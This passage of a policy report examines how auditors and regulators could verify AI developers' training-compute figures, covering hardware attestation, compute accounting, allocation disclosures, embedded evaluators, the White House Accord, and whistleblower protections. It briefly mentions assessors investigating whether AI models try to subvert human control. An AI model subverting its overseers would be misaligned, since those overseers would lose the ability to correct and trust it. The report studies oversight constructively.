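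A failed check would not show who was at fault, whichever design a regulator chose. The fingerprint of step 500,000 might not match because the developer lied, because someone recorded the wrong software version, or because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The overview recommends measuring how often honest systems fail before relying on them, and agreeing in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

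### What is ready?

As of December 2026, a regulator could use some of these techniques immediately, while others need years of development.

| Technique | What exists | What is missing for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed statements about a chip's identity, software and settings | A signed count of the training work, and protection from an owner with physical access |
| Commitments | Standard software | A duty to file them during the run |
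| Network taps | Commercial taps for stock exchanges, telecoms and security | A working gateway that both sides can trust, and taps fast enough for the traffic between training chips |
| Power sensors | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to estimate the work from the power used |
| Replay | Exact replay of inference on several Nvidia chips | A demonstration of exact replay for large-scale training |
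| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference for up to 1,024 tokens with FlashProve | An affordable proof of a full-size training step |

Designing a new chip and getting it into data centres takes years. Partly for this reason, Cankaya favours equipment that operators could add to their existing machines within weeks or months. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip-based and the external layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

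Commitments are the obvious first step because they need no new hardware and reveal nothing about the model. The AI Office could ask a developer to file one fingerprint a day during a run and to keep the records and some saved copies of the model. If a dispute arose a year later, the office could pick ten segments at random and have a trusted laboratory repeat them, accepting approximate matches where exact ones were impossible. To deceive the office, the developer would have to have started lying on the first day of the run, and its false records would have to pass the replay. The replay could confirm how many operations a job used, but someone would still have to judge whether the job was really a failed experiment.

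## What can an auditor verify when the records come from the developer?

Suppose an auditor asks a developer how much compute it used to train a model and receives five documents: the log of the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips), the finance department's internal charges, an energy estimate, the technical documentation for the AI Office, and a certificate signed by a vice-president. All five agree. But the finance department calculated its charges from the scheduler's log, and an engineer estimated the energy by multiplying the log's hours by the chips' rated power. The technical documentation and the certificate repeat the log's total. If someone left a job out of the log, all five documents omit it, so their agreement doesn't show that the log is complete.

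### Auditing a company with its own evidence

Researchers have measured how much misreporting this can allow in a related business, selling access to AI models. Sellers usually charge by the token, and some charge for "reasoning" tokens that the customer never sees. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed methods of auditing these bills.

In one method, the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with cryptographic fingerprints. The auditor then checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the model's answer. Hoque and colleagues padded the reasoning with copies of genuine blocks, which were just as relevant as the originals. The most effective version raised the token count by 1,469% on average without failing the audit, which would increase a correct charge of $100 to about $1,569. Rejecting exact copies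 helped only partly, because the researchers could still inflate the count by 687% by adding a few tokens to each copy.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that such an audit amounts to "a consistency check on the provider's own reports". The fingerprints can't show that the model generated those tokens, and the provider can run the auditor's test in private and submit only evidence that passes.

The percentages apply to those three methods and don't measure how far a developer could understate its compute. But a developer that knows which figures a regulator will compare, and how large a difference the regulator will tolerate, can also test its numbers against those limits before filing them. Hoque and colleagues recommend tying the reported count to evidence that the provider doesn't control. For compute, the hardware is the most accessible evidence of that kind.

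### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data-centre operator could use compute accounting, as in the 8,000-chip case, to show that its verified work left too little capacity for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart focus on agreements between countries, but say the approach could also work for companies.

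The auditor begins by listing the chips. China already collects similar figures nationally. Chinese operators report their computing capacity every quarter, inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). This shows how much compute a region has, measured by the chips' theoretical peak speed, but not what anyone used it for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. The amount is easier to verify because an inspector can count chips without understanding the work they do.

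Next, the auditor adds up the declared uses. For example, a developer might own a site with 10,000 H100s and report on a period of 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 chips × 2,400 hours | 24.0 |
| Serving customers | 12.0 |
| One training run, declared as 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 |
| Idle or under repair | 2.4 |
| Safety tests and small experiments | 1.2 |
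| Total declared | 24.0 |

The declared uses add up to the capacity, but the developer knew the capacity when it filled in the other rows, so the auditor has to test the individual rows.

At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP should therefore have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours, which is 2.8 million fewer than the developer logged.

### Repeated calculations and idle time

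The developer might explain that its chips did some calculations twice to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator can honestly declare the lower figure, since the European Commission doesn't count these repeated calculations. At 50% utilisation, 1.5 × 10^25 operations would take 8.4 million chip-hours, the same number our developer logged.

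The auditor shouldn't accept the explanation just because the arithmetic works. Repeating the entire forward pass adds only a third to the operations, which would bring the total to 1.33 × 10^25 and the time to 7.5 million chip-hours. The developer still has to explain the remaining 0.9 million chip-hours. It may have lost them to faults, repeated some work more than once, or trained the model for longer than it declared.

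If the whole explanation is false, the developer had 2.8 million chip-hours to spare. If the chips it reported as idle were also in use, it had 5.2 million, enough for about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly too little for a separate run above the EU threshold, so the operator's argument still holds. If 5% of the hours labelled as customer service also went to training, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the argument fails. The developer would need far fewer spare hours to continue the declared run, which is already at the threshold.

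A 1.5-fold gap may not matter much for safety. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, argues that missing a violation of less than double the limit may have limited consequences, because a model's errors fall only slowly as compute grows. This is a good reason not to treat such a gap as an emergency, but it is less useful to a regulator that must apply a fixed legal threshold, or to one facing similar gaps at several sites, which together could hide a separate run.

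Baker and colleagues explain that an auditor can't verify declared work just by confirming that the chips were switched on, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest three ways of comparing declared work with total use.

The strictest option is to credit each job only with the hours that efficient software would have needed, as in the calculation that gave 5.6 million. This prevents a developer from hiding work by claiming that its software is inefficient, but an honest developer with slow software can't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a developer speed up its software.

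The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and limit how many of those operations may be repeats. If the limit were 1.33 operations performed for each one declared, our developer would be admitting that it broke the rules by giving its explanation. The estimate is difficult to make because the energy needed for an operation varies with the kind of work.

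The auditor's remaining option is to compare power and network readings with the pattern each declared job should produce. This might expose training that the developer labelled as customer service, unless the developer could run the declared job in fewer hours and still produce the job's usual pattern.

### Showing what the chips could not have done

All of these methods require the auditor to know what the declared job was, and the auditor usually learns that from the developer's files. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator can avoid this problem by showing that its chips could not have taken part in a large run.

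Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. In ordinary training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Answering customers' questions in text takes only about 85 kilobytes a second, which fits within their example limit of 125 kilobytes a second. Even if better methods cut the traffic needed for training by a factor of 10,000, this limit would slow training about a hundredfold. An inspector could check the cables and switches without reading any code, and repeated calculations would not affect the result.

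Such a slow connection would be a considerable burden. Loading the Llama model through it would take about 75 days, so each group would need a fast connection now and then, which inspectors would also have to watch. The limit also wouldn't stop a developer from using the chips to generate training data, which requires no more communication than answering customers. It suits only chips that the developer has set aside for answering customers, so the auditor still has to examine the records of the clusters that train models.

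### Compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 call for regular public reports on compute accounting. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that advocates "pacing", its term for companies deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI.

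Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs these disclosures, because a company could break almost any limit by using compute that nobody monitors. For example, if a rule required approval before each large training run, auditors would have to know that no data centre was training without approval. Lifland describes the group's confidence in these arguments as medium.

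Dean and Larsen (2026) published a detailed procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Larsen had given feedback on Lifland's article, so the two proposals are better read as parts of one plan than as separate endorsements.

Under Dean and Larsen's procedure, each company keeps a database of everything its chips do. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For work that serves customers, it also gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will use the results in training. For research, it identifies the code and data, any other jobs that the work started, and any AI agent that launched the work. These links between jobs could help a regulator find a training run that was divided into several small jobs.

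The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute was idle. AI systems and human reviewers sort the rest according to whether it helps to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
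| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They count the 2% towards capabilities, which brings the total to 66%. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers 51%.

The company would publish its shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure, which would include any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

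### Visible compute and hidden compute

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. One is to check that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation. The other is to make sure the company is not using compute the auditor can't see.

Better records help an auditor verify only the compute they cover. Suppose a company's log covers 200,000 chips, of which 40,000 do capabilities research, and the auditor confirms every entry. The reported capabilities share of 20% is correct for those chips. If the company also rents 20,000 chips through a subsidiary and uses them all for capabilities research, the true share is 27%. The auditor could not learn this from the log and would need outside records to find the rented chips.

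Conversely, an auditor can't tell from a complete list of chips whether the company has labelled their work correctly. A regulator should therefore ask for separate error estimates for the search for hidden chips and the check of the log. If auditors combined them into one figure, a thorough check of the log could offset a weak search.

### What would a 6% error allow?

Dean and Larsen don't think their baseline procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to get around it. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

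Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. Suppose it means six percentage points of a company's total compute. Lifland mentions a 10% cap on research compute as an example. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities.

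| Permitted share for capabilities | Possible true share | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 10% | 16% | 60% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% |

An audit with this error could easily confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to about 20%, but it couldn't enforce the 5% limit, because a company could more than double its permitted research without being caught.

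It would also be too coarse to check individual training runs. If a company has the equivalent of one million H100s, 6% of its compute is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in about five days. The company could therefore carry out several undeclared runs above the threshold each month while its published shares remained accurate to within 6%.

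Reaching 6% would also be hard, since even small errors add up. For example, a company might have 100,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones, and use 30,000 of the newer ones for capabilities research. If it counts each newer chip as two older ones, the research takes 20% of its compute. If three would be more accurate, the share is 22.5%. The share rises by roughly another 3.5 points if half of the 7% it reports as idle was actually used for capabilities research. Together, these two errors would use up the whole 6%, even if no jobs were mislabelled and no chips were hidden.

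An auditor can reduce both errors. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can recalculate the shares. Power meters can show whether supposedly idle chips were busy. It will probably be harder to determine what a project was for and to find unlisted chips. The 6% estimate would be more convincing after a trial in which some company staff secretly mislabelled a known amount of compute and auditors tried to find it.

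### Capabilities work under another name

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Under this definition, a company can't exempt a project by pointing to a safety benefit. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the term is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline.

The random sample of 30 projects would be a limited check because the company writes the descriptions. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category is mislabelled, and the auditor has a one-in-ten chance of recognising a false description, the chance of catching the company is 26%. The auditor would do better to read the code and results of a few projects than to read more summaries. The sample might also miss training that the company had logged as customer service, because it covers only research projects.

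The figures can become misleading without anyone lying. If a company has promised to keep capabilities research below 20%, a manager whose department is at 21% will look again at the borderline projects and may sincerely decide that some of them are mainly about safety. Dean and Larsen warn of this kind of drift, in which people meet the target without serving its purpose.

The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal tries to avoid such judgements. It would require companies to publish the code and results of the research that counts towards their safety quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of its safety research to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful.

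The EU's rules on training compute create a similar problem because failed experiments don't count towards the total. Publishing every failed experiment would reveal too much about a developer's methods, but an auditor could check whether later models used anything from them. If the final model started from the parameters of a supposedly failed run, that run contributed to it and should count.

### Compute bought elsewhere

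A developer's records of its own chips can also be accurate but omit computing that another company does for it. For example, if the developer pays a supplier to generate training data with AI, the computing happens on the supplier's chips, and the developer's log shows only that it received a file.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of monitoring devices for AI chips, calls a version of this FLOP "laundering". A developer brings in results from an earlier or parallel job as if they were ordinary outside data, so the count for the final run omits the compute used to produce them. The study suggests recording the amount of incoming data and a fingerprint of it. An auditor could then ask where a file came from, though the fingerprint alone wouldn't show how much compute was used to produce it.

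Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can gradually start using it without explicitly deceiving anyone. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on their customers' data. The agreement would be easier to check than the amount of outside compute, because a single purchase would break it.

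Chips are scarce, so developers often make deals for outside compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes rival companies forming alliances to get compute and brokers searching the world for spare capacity. One broker found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. An auditor can't visit every such site, and a developer with dozens of suppliers could forget to report one.

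A purchase of data leaves records outside the developer's control. An auditor with access to the developer's bank statements could find the supplier and ask it what it sold. A swap would be harder to trace, for instance if two developers generated data for each other without payment.

### Deception from above and below

Dean and Larsen say that even a better reporting system might not catch executives who lie or groups within the company that act without its leaders' knowledge. These two problems require different checks.

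If the chief executive is behind the deception, the company's internal auditors may be of little use, because the chief executive can replace them or tell them which systems to examine. An outside auditor with its own access to the systems has a better chance of detecting the deception. If a research team has hidden its work from the chief executive, the internal auditors may be the best people to find it, because they know the company's systems and the chief executive wants them to succeed.

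In both cases, an auditor should ask who could have changed each record, and not only who signed the total.

### When one company makes the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model

When a developer owns its data centres, the regulator loses the cloud company's independent report. A vertically integrated company controls other stages as well, and the auditor can collect fewer independent reports with each stage it controls. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models.

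| Record | Developer that rents its chips | Vertically integrated company |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the chip | Chip maker's specification | The company's own specification |
| Number of chips | Chip maker's and server seller's sales records | Internal records, plus those of any outside factory |
| Chip-hours | Cloud company's bill | Internal charges between departments |
| Network activity | Cloud company's monitoring | The company's own monitoring |
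| Purpose of each job | Developer's statement | Developer's statement |
| Electricity | Power supplier's meter | Power supplier's meter, unless the site generates its own power |

Every hardware estimate of training compute depends on the chip's peak speed, which is easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues note that a chip vendor could collude with the operator to misstate it. A developer that designs its own chip could misstate it without a vendor's help. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones or, for more precision, scanning its internal layers. If the developer offers the same chip through a public cloud service, an auditor could also rent it and measure its speed.

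Losing the cloud company's bill and network data limits the auditor more. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer that runs its own data centre and claims to use 80% of it for inference and 20% for training, when it is using the whole site for one large training run. On a site with 10,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, the declared training would total 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. The actual total would be 3.4 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The power supplier's meter would show a busy site in both cases.

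An unrelated cloud company might notice that the chips were exchanging data as they do in training. In an integrated company, the people who could notice this are the developer's own employees. Seferis and Fist's proposed method for detecting divided runs has the same weakness because it relies on what cloud providers can see.

Ordinary disclosure rules don't necessarily distinguish between the two arrangements. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about training from one release to the next, uses a checklist that includes who supplied the compute, and the developer's own cluster is an acceptable answer. That answer may be complete and truthful, but a regulator should treat it as a warning that the usual second report doesn't exist.

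If an integrated company rents 40% of its chips to cloud customers, the customers' bills and payments can confirm that part of its accounts. If a separate factory makes its chips, the factory's records show how many it shipped. But for the chips the company uses itself, the auditor has little outside evidence beyond the electricity meter. Measurements inside the data centre, such as network taps, would therefore add the most at integrated companies.

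### Why more records can still help

Still, lying gets harder as more records have to agree, even if they all belong to the developer. To disguise the run on the 10,000 chips, the company would have to change more than the scheduler's log. The network team has traffic readings, the storage team has records of saved models, and researchers have discussed the results in messages and meetings. Budget requests from before the run may show what it was for. People kept these records for their own work, often before anyone had a reason to falsify them.

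Changing all those records takes more people, and any of them might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing the deception in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and about 64% with 50. People who share a motive or fear the same manager won't decide independently, but a larger conspiracy is still generally harder to keep secret.

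Redundant reporting works only if different people and systems produced the records. If one program generates all of a company's reports from a single database, a person with access could change them all at once. Auditors should therefore ask for original records from several teams instead of more summaries of the same log.

Legal liability further discourages developers from falsifying disclosures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on compute, so they want the disclosures moved as soon as possible to a venue with stronger penalties, such as companies' financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

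They expect the prospect of liability to lead companies to check themselves, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. This seems most likely to help with deception that the leadership doesn't know about. Executives who already know that a figure is false would weigh the penalty against the chance that someone could prove it.

That chance depends on what the company has promised. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state that they are neither using outside compute to get around the limit nor misclassifying capabilities work. The statement about outside compute would be easier to enforce, because a single invoice can disprove a company's claim that it bought no AI-generated training data. To decide whether a project was mainly about safety, as the company declared, a court might have to choose between the opinions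 of two experts.

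## Who can check a developer from the inside, and how independent are they?

If a developer describes a training run as a failed experiment, outsiders have little evidence to contradict the claim. An engineer who worked on the run, or an auditor who has read the team's messages, may know whether it is true. Their evidence is most valuable if it can reach a regulator without management's permission, because managers who approved a false disclosure could otherwise withhold evidence against it. Embedded evaluators, hired auditors, government inspectors and employees differ in how freely they can report to a regulator without that permission.

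### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and have access to some of its internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

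Previously, METR depended on what Anthropic sent it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Embedded staff can look for evidence themselves and talk to the people who produced it.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

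The architecture includes the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Without it, METR's staff couldn't make the parameter estimate and would struggle to check a utilisation figure. They could still compare the chip-hours in the scheduler's log with the bills from cloud companies, if Anthropic let them see both.

Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access as an alternative. METR's team may therefore be able to see Anthropic's compute records, but the published terms don't specify whether it will check them, and nobody has announced that it will.

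Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. If compute falls into one of those categories, METR could presumably still say that a declared total was wrong without giving the right one, which would be enough for a regulator to start asking questions.

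Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

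METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top access tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a specific task:

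| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These tasks don't include checking a compute figure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's examples of what assessors may see, which include saved copies of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The examples don't include compute records. METR can sample the model's attempts during the reinforcement learning run, but it would need the total number of tokens and the model's size to estimate the run's compute.

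Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

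Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious gap for compute reporting, because a developer can argue that it needn't report such models to the European Commission. An assessor who came across one could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI restricts its access to employees and its use of what they say. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition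 that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly failed experiment had produced part of the final model. Apollo would need either records that proved it or confirmation from OpenAI, the company the engineer was accusing. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but can withhold it for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

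### Hired auditors and the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, is a voluntary agreement from September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main commitments. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December.

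The companies choose their own auditors. The Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to measure the controls against.

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended. The four commitments don't mention compute, who pays the auditor, or who may redact the findings. They amount to layered certification unless the auditor takes its own measurements, because the internal team, the auditor and the board committee could all rely on the same scheduler log.

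Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

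A month later, Anthropic listed financial independence among evaluators' needs. Accenture has many other clients, so one contract may not make it dependent. But it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
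| Who pays? | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment | Not specified |
| What may they see? | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with three exclusions | Agreed models, records and staff | Not specified |
| Who may redact or delay? | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Not specified |
| Are compute records in scope? | Not specified | Not among OpenAI's examples | Not mentioned |

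### Government inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't end their visit, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Clubic notes that Anthropic considers the comparison imperfect.

US officials have some access to models, also by agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would keep its rules for vetting models secret and that companies could choose whether to take part. An official who tests a finished model can see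 what it does but can only roughly estimate the compute used to train it.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also require access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. The developer wouldn't choose these experts or be able to veto their conclusions. The office could combine their work with a formal request for the scheduler's log and the cloud bills. But it has no permanent staff inside any developer, so it has to suspect something before it knows what to request.

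### How much assurance does an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without checking it.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
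| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a view of the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To verify a compute figure, an AAL-1 auditor might check the developer's arithmetic. An AAL-2 auditor could read the scheduler's log, compare it with bills and interview the people who ran the jobs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out forged logs and hidden clusters. That would probably require network taps and replay of a kind nobody has yet demonstrated on a large training run.

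Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in what auditors should be able to see, along with training processes, governance records and staff interviews. By that standard, the late-2026 agreements are incomplete. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire once the facts behind them change. For example, a compute total that was accurate in June may be out of date by August if the developer has continued training the model.

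One proposal would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the proposal's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, although these rules would constrain them too.

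California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since companies hold much of the expertise and governments risk acting too early or too late. They find that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations that could do the checking, and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

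The careers of the report's contributors show how small this field is. One member of the writing group works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and a third has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. One adviser is now at OpenAI. This doesn't cast doubt on the findings, but it is a reason to have cooling-off periods.

### What an employee can know

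Employees already have access to a developer's internal work. They may know why a job ran, whether anyone used its results and who asked for a label to be changed. A cloud company can't supply any of this, and an auditor may not find it in the records. An employee's direct report to a regulator is also independent, because it doesn't pass through the managers who signed the disclosure.

That employee may still see only part of the evidence. An engineer sees the chip-hours but not the notice that the lawyers sent to the Commission, and the lawyers may be unable to read the logs. The EU figures are confidential, so an engineer who knows that a run took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP may not know that the company recorded 9 × 10^24.

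This division of knowledge greatly reduces the chance of a report. Suppose 50 people know how large the run was, but only two of them have also seen the figure in the company's documentation. If each has a 2% chance per year of speaking up, as in the previous section's example, the chance that at least one of the two reports a false figure within a year is about 4%, compared with 64% if all 50 had seen it. A regulator could require the developer to show all 50 people the documented figure, which would take almost no effort and wouldn't require the figure to leave the company.

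Employees can also be wrong or hold a grudge. Someone who left a project early may not know that a later run replaced the one they worked on. A regulator should therefore use tips mainly to decide which records to request.

### Legal protection in California and the EU

SB 53 prohibits developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law, or activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. Developers can't use a contract to prevent these reports. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

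This protection applies only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the scheduler, or an accountant who notices an odd cloud bill, might not qualify. They would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law to a government agency.

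In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers more than employees, including contractors and people who work for suppliers, so it could also protect someone at a cloud company. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, and they don't have to tell their employer first. If the employer later dismisses or demotes them, it has to prove it had another reason. A confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

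The two systems leave a gap for employees who want to report a false compute figure. Only the EU requires developers to disclose the figure, but many of the people who know the true number work in California. An engineer in San Francisco may be unable to use European employment protections against an American employer, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities an employee can report to. The engineer couldn't easily report the problem to California's attorney general either, because a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is below the state's threshold and a false European filing may not break any Californian law.

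A federal law could protect more people within the United States, though it might not close this gap. EY (2026) describes a discussion draft from two House members, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would protect whistleblowers and require third-party audits.

### Retaliation and confidentiality

An employee may not be willing to risk a career by reporting, even with a legal right to compensation. A case can take years, and few other companies have similar work for a specialist in large training runs. Much of an employee's pay may also be in company shares, which would lose value if the report led to a large fine. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later released former employees from those terms.

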